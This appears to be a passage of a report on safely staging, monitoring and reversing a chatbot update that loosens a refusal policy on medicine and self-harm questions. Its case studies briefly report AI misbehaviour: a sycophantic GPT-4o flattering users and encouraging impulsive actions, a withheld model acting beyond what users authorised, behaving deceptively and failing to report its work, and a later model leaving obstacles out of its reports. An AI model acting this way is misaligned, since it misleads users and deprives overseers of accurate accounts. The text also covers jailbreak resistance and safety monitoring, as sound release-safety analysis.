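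A formal trial with consent can provide more protection. For the trial described by Fang and colleagues, OpenAI and MIT obtained approval from an outside review board, registered their questions in advance, and got explicit consent from adult participants. They paid participants $100 for completing the study, listed mental health resources in the consent form and after every survey, and watched for extreme use. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), states that users should be informed of, and opt in to, any experiment on the platform relating to emotional well-being. OpenAI may not have meant to include ordinary A/B tests of new models, but the principle seems to apply when a change is known to affect conversations about self-harm.

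The trial also shows how much evidence researchers can lose by requiring consent. Of 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed it, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, close to the required minimum, so few resembled someone who talks to it for hours at night. A trial this size also can't measure very rare harms.

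For a looser self-harm policy, a developer could run a trial small enough to supervise closely, enrolling adults with past suicidal thoughts and keeping clinicians available throughout. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in which clinicians supervised every response, though most of the studies reviewed reported no human monitoring. A small trial could reveal answers that distressed people find dangerous or dismissive, but it would not show how often harm occurs among millions of users.

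### Protecting people who have not been asked

If the developer goes on to run a large A/B test, it can treat users with the same care in both arms when it detects that they are in crisis. The chatbot in the student therapy pilot described in *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate human follow-up. A company with hundreds of millions of users probably can't provide that follow-up, but it can make both versions withhold information about dangerous doses and offer a crisis line.

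The developer should still count flagged users in the group it first assigned them to. The new version might encourage people to say more about their distress, so the software might flag more of them. If the developer dropped flagged users from the results, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

An independent safety monitor is a person or small committee, outside the product team, that reviews results while the test runs and can stop it. Many drug trials have one. Unlike the graders, the monitor has to know which version produced which results. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* argues for continuous, independent oversight of mental health chatbots. Independence matters because a team that has promised a launch date has a reason to explain away an early bad result.

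The monitor also needs stopping rules written before the test. Suppose the two arms are the same size and the monitor acts once reviewers have found eight dangerous answers in total. If the versions are equally safe, each dangerous answer is equally likely to come from either arm. The table shows how three rules would perform.

| Stop if the new version gave | Chance of stopping if both are equally safe | Chance of stopping if the new version gives three times as many dangerous answers |
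|---|---|---|
| At least 7 of the 8 | 4% | 37% |
| At least 6 of the 8 | 14% | 68% |
| At least 5 of the 8 | 36% | 89% |

The first rule resembles the usual standard for statistical significance but would miss a threefold increase in dangerous answers more than half the time. The second or third rule is more suitable because continuing a test by mistake may harm a user, which is far worse than the developer losing some time by stopping one unnecessarily. The monitor should also be able to pause the test after a single very serious answer.

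### What would each side accept?

A supporter of testing the looser medicine policy could accept strict safeguards if they did not delay useful answers indefinitely. An opponent could accept a test without individual consent if the developer first showed, using simulated users and a trial with consenting participants, that the new version was not worse for people in crisis by more than an agreed margin. The developer would also have to tell users plainly about the test, let them opt out, keep suspected minors on the old version, and judge success by the quality of answers rather than the time users spent.

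The risk would be much smaller if the same crisis handling were used in both arms and after release. Software that detected 80% of people in crisis would miss 80 each week, about four of them in a 5% test group. The new version answers 90% of their questions and the old one 40%, so the test would produce about two extra answers a week to people in crisis, or eight over four weeks instead of the 40 in the unprotected test.

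Some opponents would still object that those eight people had not agreed to the risk. The same objection applies to a full release, which would give the same answers to many more people without asking them. Keeping the old policy would avoid that risk, but thousands of parents, carers and patients would continue to get refusals each week. If the earlier evidence is good and an independent monitor can stop the test, running it seems more defensible than either alternative. If the new version has already done clearly worse with simulated users in crisis, neither side should accept the test.

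Even an ethically acceptable A/B test would include so few people with an undetected crisis that it could reveal only a gross failure. The developer could use it to learn whether parents and carers get better answers, but not to claim that the new version is safe for someone hiding a suicidal crisis.

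## How should the release be staged, and what can each stage detect?

An A/B test is usually one step in a staged release, in which the developer gives a change to a few people first and widens it as evidence comes in. Software engineers call the first small release a canary. Google's guidance chapter *Canarying Releases* explains that a canary limits the harm from a faulty version. If the version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

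These methods work best for faults like crashes, which show up in the server's records within seconds. The server records a dangerous answer about an overdose as a successful reply, like any other. A developer loosening a refusal policy can use the same stages, but has to work out whether each one could reveal the harm in question.

### Hidden runs and staff use

The first stage is a hidden run. The developer sends a copy of each live message to the new version and grades its reply, while the user sees only the old version's reply. This resembles deployment simulation, but the messages are current and the new version can run on the product's own software. That should avoid the mismatch behind OpenAI's worst forecasting errors. Because no user sees the new replies, the run can cover all traffic. In the medicine example, that means 20,000 overdose questions a week, 400 of them from people in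 crisis. A hidden run is especially good for testing a new safety classifier, since the developer can list every request it would have let through.

Like deployment simulation, a hidden run misses everything after the first new reply. If the model can send emails or edit files, the developer also has to stop the hidden copy from doing so.

Next, the company's own staff use the new version. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* starts with this stage, using staff requests to check whether a new coding model needs a larger quota, extra processing of its output or bug fixes from its supplier. Staff can also notice problems that nobody wrote a test for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers thought the overly flattering GPT-4o update felt slightly off. But the offline tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the model,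 so OpenAI released it. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day, and by 27 April the problem was obvious.

A longer A/B test using the same ratings and usage figures would probably also have supported the update. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when those metrics look good.

Staff can also miss a fault because their version differs from the public one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse in March and April 2026. One was a bug that made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce internally, and engineers took over a week to find the cause. Another change, an instruction to write shorter answers, passed several weeks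 of internal testing. Anthropic withdrew it four days after release, when a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one measure.

None of these changes loosened a refusal policy, but staff could miss a safety problem in the same way if their accounts had different safeguards. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version. Even then, few employees are likely to discuss their own suicidal thoughts on a system their colleagues are testing.

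### Volunteers and a small random share

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" stage for users who opt in. Volunteers can explain what went wrong, but they are not typical users. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, note that people whose earlier treatments failed may be more likely to join a drug study. Similarly, people annoyed by refusals may be the most eager to try a looser chatbot. Their many newly allowed requests would help the developer see the range of what people ask, but would give a poor estimate of how often other users ask it.

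A small random share of users, often around 1%, gives the first fair comparison between the two versions in real use. Google's guidance includes several rules that apply here:

- Compare the two versions over the same period, because behaviour before and after a change can differ for other reasons, such as a weekend.
- Record results separately for each version, or the large group on the old one will hide the problem.
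- Test one change at a time.
- Run the stage for at least as long as one complete piece of work takes.

Anthropic's three changes show why the third rule matters. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. For a chatbot, a complete piece of work may be a conversation lasting several days. The developer should also keep each user on the same version throughout the conversation, since one reply influences what the user writes next.

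Google suggests judging the smallest stage by the clearest signs of failure and adding subtler measures as the stages grow. For a looser refusal policy, the developer could first check that refusals have fallen only on the intended topics and that crisis handling still works. A small unannounced stage misses the effects of publicity as well as rare harms. Most people in it won't know that the chatbot now answers questions it used to refuse, and someone looking for help with fraud is unlikely to be included.

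### Wider shares, regions and products

The developer then widens the release, for example to 10% and then 50% of users. These stages bring in more unusual requests, and news of the change begins to spread. If the developer picks the extra users at random, it can still compare the two versions fairly.

Companies often widen a release by subscription or product instead. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to eligible paid plans but not to free users. In May it had released GPT-5.5 Instant to everyone, but Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the enhanced personalisation went first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web. This order may suit a company's computing capacity or sales, but paying subscribers are not a random sample of users, so a month with few problems among them would be weak evidence about teenagers on free accounts.

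Releasing by region can reveal problems with a language or a local crisis line. The developer should still split users at random within each region, because countries differ in more ways than the model version they receive. Each product also needs its own check, because system prompts and other safeguards may differ between products. GitLab lets selected customers opt out before a full rollout, and a school or a helpline might want the same choice about a looser policy.

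### How many conversations reveal a rare harm?

Suppose each relevant conversation goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of *n* conversations go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the new version gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 overdose questions, the developer needs about 3,000 of these questions for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. A stage with 1% of traffic supplies 200 a week, so this would take 15 weeks. After the first week, the chance of having seen a failure is 18%.

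The same formula shows what a clean result means. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with no failures in *n* conversations is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" for surgical complications that have not yet appeared, provided there are more than 30 patients.

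The table applies the rule to the medicine example, for everyone who asks about an overdose and for people in crisis.

| Share of users | Overdose questions a week | Weeks to reach 3,000 | From people in crisis, a week | Weeks to reach 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 15 | 4 | 750 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1.5 | 40 | 75 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0.3 | 200 | 15 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 0.15 | 400 | 7.5 |

After 15 weeks at 1% of traffic, the developer would have seen only 60 conversations with people in crisis. If none went wrong, the failure rate for this group could still be as high as 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. At full release, that rate would mean 20 dangerous answers a week. A week and a half at 10% would also produce 60 conversations, so it would be no more reassuring about this group.

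These figures are minimums. If reviewers recognise only 80% of dangerous answers, the developer needs 3,750 conversations instead of 3,000. Several conversations with one person also provide less evidence than the same number with different people.

A single failure doesn't show that the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version fails 1 time in 1,000 and the new one fails twice as often. Even if the developer knows the old rate exactly, it needs about 9,000 relevant conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Collecting them takes 45 weeks at 1% of traffic, or 4.5 weeks at 10%.

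Finding an unexpected kind of failure is even harder. Williams and colleagues looked for new problems in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and assumed that their audit would detect a problem only if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds of problem, they could expect to find only those that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 replies.

### Getting more evidence from a small stage

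Reviewers should read far more of the risky conversations than a random sample would give them. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, so a reviewer reading 1,000 random replies would have less than a 4% chance of finding one. In the medicine example, a 1% stage produces 200,000 conversations a week, about 200 of which are overdose questions. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about two of these, but reviewers could read all 200 if software found them. Reviewers also need to read a smaller random sample, because the software will miss some risky conversations. As when replaying refused messages, the developer has to weight the results to estimate the overall failure rate.

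A stage with 1% of traffic includes only four people in crisis a week, and oversampling can't increase that number. A hidden run on all traffic would supply 3,000 conversations with people in crisis in seven and a half weeks without showing anyone the new answers, though it would test only the first reply. Simulated users can test the rest of the conversation, but less realistically.

The developer then has to combine these sources. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) argues that a study with no observed events should be analysed together with what people already knew. It warns that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions when used in later calculations. Suppose 900 simulated conversations with people in crisis produced no dangerous answers, and the developer counts every ten as one real conversation. Adding the resulting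 90 clean conversations to the 60 from the live stage lowers the upper bound from 5% to 3 ÷ 150, or 2%.

The ten-to-one rate is a judgement, and the developer should set it before seeing the live results. OpenAI's offline and online results on self-harm have disagreed more than once, so a generous rate would be hard to defend. Bad offline results also count. If tests with simulated users had shown a 2% failure rate, 60 real conversations would still contain no failures about 30% of the time, so a clean result would be little reason to dismiss the simulation.

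Some failures are rare because few people ask the question, and others because the model seldom gives the bad answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an offline method for estimating how often the second kind occurs. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers to a prompt, and weight each one by how much more or less likely the real model is to write it. This estimates the real model's failure rate from far fewer samples than sampling the real model directly. A developer could use the method to estimate how often the model gives harmful answers to known overdose questions, but not how many people in crisis will ask them.

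The evidence needed should determine how long each stage lasts. Google advises teams to consider their release schedule when setting a canary's length, since a company that releases daily can't run one canary for a week. That makes sense for detecting crashes, but for a looser refusal policy, the developer should first decide how many relevant conversations it needs and then choose a share of users and a duration that will supply them.

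### Looking at the results more than once

Developers usually check results on a dashboard while a stage is running, and each check is another chance for random variation to appear significant. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly false alarms accumulate when two treatments are equally good, and how strict each test must be to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

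| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level for each test that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Pocock illustrates the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. This difference would have been significant in a single test at the 5% level, but it did not meet the 1.6% level required for five looks. Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive.

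Other designs use a very strict significance level at early looks and one close to the ordinary level at the end. According to *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, one such design with a single early look raised the maximum sample from 500 people per group to between 502 and 519, depending on the permitted reasons for stopping early. For continuous monitoring, *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes tests whose results stay valid whenever someone looks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation that tested for a non-existent effect after every ten participants, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while an always-valid test kept the false positive rate below 5%.

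As with the stopping rules for an A/B test, extra false alarms about dangerous answers are more tolerable than widening a harmful release because one week's results happened to look good. Suppose the new version is worse by exactly the non-inferiority margin. A single test at the usual one-sided level of 2.5% would pass it one time in 40. If the developer checks the results ten times and widens the release at the first pass, Pocock's figures imply that this version would pass about one time in ten. The developer should therefore apply the strict correction for repeated checks to decisions to widen, and a more sensitive rule to decisions to stop.

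### Harms that take months to appear

A stage of several weeks would miss some harms, however many people were in it. Emotional dependence may build up over months, and a person who gets slightly worse advice each week may not reach a crisis until long after the release is complete. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. A two-week stage with a million users includes many people but follows them only briefly.

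The developer can keep a small random group on the old refusal policy after everyone else has moved to the new one, and compare the groups for six months or a year. In the medicine example, a 1% group would go without about 98 useful answers a week. The comparison should include people who stop using the chatbot. Hammad and colleagues warn that a drug trial can mislead when patients leave one group more often than the other, and users harmed by the new version may be the ones who leave.

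Frequent upgrades make such a comparison difficult. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default after about two months. Axios reports that paid users could keep it for three more months, but people who choose to keep an old model are not a random group. To maintain the comparison, the developer would have to carry the old refusal policy over into each new model. The results would also come too late for the release decision, so they could only help the developer decide later whether to reverse or revise the change.

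### The cost of going slowly

Slow stages prolong the harm that over-refusal already does. In the medicine example, the new version would answer 9,800 more questions a week from people who are not in crisis. Holding it at 1% for 15 weeks would leave about 146,000 of those questions refused.

The objection is right about very small stages that last for months. Fifteen weeks at 1% and a week and a half at 10% produce the same 3,000 conversations, expose the same expected number of people in crisis and give roughly the same evidence. But the model refuses only about 13,000 useful questions during the larger stage. Starting at 1% limits how many people a gross fault reaches before the developer reacts, and three days at that level is enough. Those days supply about 86 overdose questions, which give a 99% chance of seeing a fault that spoils one answer in 20.

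Medical researchers face a similar choice when one treatment looks better partway through a trial. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, stopping early may be ethically imperative if the evidence is strong enough, but an early significant result is not enough on its own. Similarly, even strong evidence that parents benefit from a looser refusal policy would not show how much risk it poses to people in crisis.

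The developer can get some of the benefit sooner by releasing the low-risk parts of the change first. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 when it allowed everyday biology questions and kept virology and toxicology blocked. In the medicine example, the looser policy could apply to questions about safe storage or a missed dose for all users after a short stage. For questions about dangerous amounts, it could apply to 10% of users for four or five weeks, which is long enough to detect a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 failure rate. Waiting longer would add little evidence about people in crisis, because testing that group would take 75 weeks at that share. The developer has to protect them through offline tests, the hidden run, and crisis handling that stays in place after the release.

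## What should be monitored, and when should the change be reversed?

After full release, the developer has to keep looking for harms that were too rare or too slow to appear in the earlier stages. By then, it should also have decided what would make it restore the old policy. Otherwise, it will have to argue about thresholds while people are still getting the answers that raised concern.

### What to watch

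The main evidence comes from a weekly sample of real conversations. An automated grader labels the sample, and people review part of it. The developer should start sampling several weeks before the change, because the rate of bad replies varies from week to week even when the model stays the same. It should select conversations the same way throughout, or a change in the sampling could look like a change in the model.

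The grader has to judge what an answer contains, not only whether the model refused. With GPT-5, OpenAI began training models to give "safe completions", which limit an answer to a safe level of detail instead of simply accepting or refusing the request. OpenAI reported that this improved safety, especially on requests with both good and bad uses. But such a model's refusal rate could stay the same while its answers became more dangerous.

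Graders see only the conversation, so the developer also needs users, relatives, doctors and journalists to report what happened afterwards. For each report, a reviewer should find the conversation, check which version of the model wrote the answer, and run the same messages through the old version to see whether it would have refused. Reports arrive late, their number rises with press coverage, and the people worst affected may never send one. A fall in reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a single credible report can be important.

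Monitoring should track both the number of attempts to get round the policy and the share that succeed. Loosening should reduce attempts, because honest users no longer have to reword their questions, but this drop can hide a rise in successful attempts. For example, if weekly attempts to get still-forbidden answers fall from 1,000 to 600 but the success rate rises from 5% to 10%, the model gives 60 forbidden answers a week instead of 50. A new version can also lose resistance to jailbreaks even if its developer did not mean to loosen anything. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found both models had become less resistant and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly solved.

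The developer should record all these measures separately by language, age group and product. If 2% of conversations are in one language and harmful answers in that language become five times as common, the overall rate rises by only 8%. Small groups produce few cases a week, so the developer may have to combine several weeks of data before drawing a conclusion.

The developer should also monitor over-refusal. Reviewers can read a sample of refusals each week and mark those where the new policy permits an answer. If the model still declines most of the requests the change was meant to allow, users bear the risk of the change with little benefit. Over-refusal can also return when the developer updates the model for another reason.

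### Correcting the grader's count

When harmful answers are rare, a grader's raw count can be badly wrong, because even a tiny error rate on safe conversations produces many false flags. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers it leaves alone. Together they determine how many conversations it flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

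Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader flags 0.30% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8%. Then

true rate = (0.003 + 0.998 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.001 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 0.125%.

In 100,000 conversations, about 125 contain a harmful answer. The grader flags 100 of them and misses 25. It also flags about 200 safe conversations, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong.

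This estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 99.9%, the true rate would be 0.25%, and at 99.7% it would be zero. Measuring specificity precisely enough would require people to read many conversations. Even after they had checked the grader on 10,000 safe ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.23%.

It is cheaper to have people read the flagged conversations. If they confirm 100 of the 300, the developer can calculate

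true rate = flagged rate × share confirmed ÷ sensitivity = 0.30% × ⅓ ÷ 0.80 = 0.125%.

This needs no estimate of specificity, and reading 300 conversations narrows the range to roughly 0.10% to 0.15%, provided the sensitivity is right.

Sensitivity is harder to check on live traffic. Only 25 of the 99,700 unflagged conversations contain a harmful answer, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding any. The developer should instead test the grader on conversations already known to be harmful, including some written by the new version, because a change in style could make the grader miss more harmful answers. If the true rate doubled to 0.25% while sensitivity dropped to 50%, the flagged rate would rise only from 0.30% to 0.32%, and a developer that looked only at flags would probably dismiss the difference as noise.

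### An alarm that adds up small excesses

A moderate rise in harm may never produce one shocking week. The developer can detect it with a running total that adds up small excesses, which quality-control engineers call a CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum). Each week it calculates

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + count − *k*),

where *count* is the number of confirmed cases that week and *k* is an allowance for normal variation. *S* grows when the counts stay above *k* and shrinks when they stay below it. The max stops a run of good weeks from building up credit that could hide a later rise.

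Suppose reviewers in the medicine example normally confirm 5 dangerous answers a week, and the developer wants to know quickly if the rate has doubled to 10. If the cases are independent, the best value of *k* is

*k* = (10 − 5) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 5) ≈ 7.2.

With an alarm at 8, four mildly bad weeks are enough to trigger it.

| Week | Confirmed cases | Cases − 7.2 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −1.2 | 0 |
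| 2 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 11 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.8 | 8.4 (alarm) |

With these values, each additional point of *S* doubles how well the recent counts fit a rate of 10 compared with a rate of 5. At the alarm level, *S* = 8, they fit the higher rate 2⁸, or 256, times as well as the lower one.

No week in the table would justify an alarm by itself. At the normal rate, a rule that reacted to any single week with a count of 11 or more would cause a false alarm about once every 73 weeks. The cumulative alarm goes off by chance less than once in five years on average, and it detects a true doubling of the rate in three to four weeks.

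These figures assume steady traffic and a constant amount of reviewing. If the number of overdose questions grows by 20%, the baseline becomes 6 cases a week and the developer has to recalculate *k*. If the counts before the change varied more than chance would predict, the alarm level should be higher. The alarm in the table is delayed until week six if reviewers take two weeks to confirm a case. A lasting rise to 6 or 7 cases might go unnoticed for a long time, because it stays below *k*. Comparing everyone else with the small group kept on the old policy is a better way to find a rise of that size.

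### How OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's reversal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is one of the few reversals with a detailed public account. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, but it did not loosen a refusal policy. OpenAI wrote that the new version also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behaviour could put users' mental health at risk.

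The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control.

OpenAI gave good offline and A/B test results more weight than the concerns of some expert testers, which were mainly about the model's tone and style, and later called this the wrong decision. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and topics such as suicide.

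The release and reversal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:** OpenAI releases the update.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI edits the system prompt late at night to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours because it wants to keep the service stable.

OpenAI edited the prompt first, which was the fastest change it could make. The edit could not undo the training, but it reduced the problem while the company prepared the full reversal. Restoring the old version also removed any improvements in the update, such as fresher data.

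The company could react this fast partly because the fault was easy to see. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which meant many people saw the fault within hours. Slightly worse answers to people hiding a suicidal crisis would cause no such outcry. If exposure lasted four days, as with GPT‑4o, the change in the medicine example would lead to about 115 extra answers to people in crisis. If the developer had to wait three or four weeks for a cumulative alarm, there would be 600 to 800.

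OpenAI's account mentions no threshold that the company had set before the release. The developer Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation thin but compared the longer one to a good report on a computer outage.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI said it would run early tests with volunteers, act on testers' impressions, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and explain even small updates. It also said that problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a release.

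OpenAI has made progress on testing for emotional reliance. In 2025 it was researching the problem but did not yet test for it as part of its release process. By 2026 its system cards included emotional reliance scores. The tests have not prevented every problem, though, since the rate of replies encouraging emotional reliance rose about two and a half times when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2.

OpenAI also explains small updates better than it used to. It did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. For an October 2026 update to two smaller models, it published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The report has sections on users under 18, simulated mental health conversations and cases that users had flagged. The promise about volunteers covered only "some cases", so it is hard to say what would break it.

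Poor test results have not consistently blocked releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol even though they did worse on self-harm tests with simulated users, because it saw no increase in bad answers online. It had made a similar decision with GPT-4o, when it gave a reassuring online test more weight than a warning from another source. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the later online measurements covered answers about self-harm, while the 2025 GPT-4o test mostly measured whether users liked the model.

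### The release OpenAI stopped

The best evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to block releases is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within the scope the user had authorised and on telling the user what work it had done. Neither shortfall concerned the model's refusal policy.

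The two failings are worse together because a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the model doesn't report. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and went beyond requests without checking back. The problem may have been a side effect of an improvement. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

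OpenAI stopped before release, so it avoided exposing the public to the fault or taking away something people had begun to rely on. Stopping still had drawbacks for the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI kept the base model for future versions, so it did not lose all the work.

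Jain's statement included no score or threshold, so it is hard to judge the next release by the same standard. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Reporting such obstacles is close to half of the standard GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than the withheld model, but outsiders could have checked this if the threshold had been published.

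### Writing the rollback criteria

A rollback criterion is a condition, written before release, under which the developer reverses the change. It should name a measure, a threshold, a time limit, the person who decides, and the version or setting to restore. The table shows criteria that the developer in the medicine example might write, with invented values.

| Measure | Threshold | Decide within | Who decides | What comes back |
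|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury after a newly allowed answer | One credible report | 4 hours | Safety lead on duty | Old policy on dangerous amounts, in every product |
| Crisis handling stops working in a product or language | One confirmed fault | 1 hour | Engineer on duty | Old policy there until the fix works |
| Dangerous answers about overdoses | Cumulative alarm reaches 8 | 1 day | Safety lead | Old policy on dangerous amounts |
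| Dangerous answers to suspected minors | Separate cumulative alarm | 1 day | Safety lead | Old policy for suspected minors |
| Refusals of permitted questions | Still above 40% after four weeks | 1 week | Safety and product leads | Old version, unless a fix is ready |

When the time limit runs out, the safest default is to restore the old policy unless the named person has recorded a reason to keep the new one. Otherwise, a team can postpone the decision by asking for more data while the looser policy stays in place.

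The people who decide whether to reverse the change should not need the product team's agreement. Jackson argues that no private company should decide alone whether a powerful model is safe to release, because each has strong financial reasons to say yes. The same incentives discourage a company from reversing a change, especially one that users like. An outside body could review the criteria for reversal and check later whether the company followed them, but someone inside the company with the authority to act has to make any decision due within hours.

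The developer also has to make sure that the old version still works. Months after a change, the system prompt, classifiers and tools may be different, and the old model may behave unexpectedly with them. OpenAI needed about a day to restore a version of GPT-4o that it had replaced only a few days earlier. Keeping the old version running for a small group of users, and practising the switch back before release, should make a reversal quicker and safer.

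After a reversal, conversations already in progress may still contain newly allowed answers, and the restored version might continue in the same way. For the riskiest subjects, the developer can check the next reply with a safety classifier or ask the user to start a new conversation.

### One case or a rate?

One case should be enough to reverse the change if the event is very severe and would hardly ever happen under the old policy. Deaths are one example, because waiting for a statistically significant number of them would be indefensible. Another is a total failure of crisis handling, which the developer can confirm directly without statistics. The same threshold could also apply when a newly allowed answer gives real help with a weapon, or when the model sends explicit sexual content to a user already identified as a child.

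A rule that reverses the change after a single case will cause some false alarms. Suppose credible reports of a death would arrive about once every two years under either version of the policy. The chance of at least one in the first six months is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, so the rule would reverse a harmless change about one time in five. That false-alarm rate seems acceptable when the harm is a death, but the rule would be unworkable for ordinary bad answers. With a baseline of 5 dangerous answers a week, it would almost certainly reverse any change in its first week, including one that made the model safer.

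A reversal prompted by one death should be treated as a pause, because nobody would see the poisonings that better answers had prevented. If the reviewers find that the old version would have given the same answer, the developer can restore the change. If the answer was newly allowed and probably contributed to the death, the developer should find out how many similar conversations there have been before deciding whether to restore it. The benefits should count in that decision, but they don't justify continuing to allow the answers during the review.

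Some bad answers occur under every version, so the developer needs statistics to tell whether their rate has changed. The developer should use the cumulative alarm for common failures and reserve rules triggered by a single case for a short list of events. If the list grows too long, false alarms will become frequent and staff will learn to ignore them.

### Reversing part of the change

A developer can often reverse only part of the change. It can restore the old policy for one subject, one group of users or one product, or it can lower a classifier's threshold without changing the model. In the medicine example, suppose a quarter of the newly answered questions concern dangerous amounts and the rest concern missed doses or safe storage. Restoring the old policy only for dangerous amounts would mean refusing about 2,450 more questions a week from people who are not in crisis, instead of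 9,800 under a full reversal.

A partial reversal works only if the developer knows where the harm comes from. If dangerous answers have risen because the new model detects distress less often, tightening the rules on overdoses will not help a suicidal user who asks about a bridge. In that case, the developer should restore the whole old version while it investigates. Edits to the system prompt don't reach companies that build directly on the model, so they need a different fix or at least a warning.

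The partly reversed version is also an untested combination. A stricter prompt added to a looser model might block the wrong questions or have little effect in long conversations. Before relying on it, the developer should rerun the offline tests, starting with the failures that caused the reversal, and reset the cumulative alarm so that its counts cover only the new setting.

### The cost to people who rely on the change

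Reversal harms some users. In the medicine example, if a false alarm brings back the whole old policy for two weeks, the chatbot will refuse about 19,600 more questions from parents, carers and patients. Some of these people will have come to depend on the answers, and a company may have built a service around those answers. This harm grows over time, so a reversal in the second week usually does less damage than one in the sixth month.

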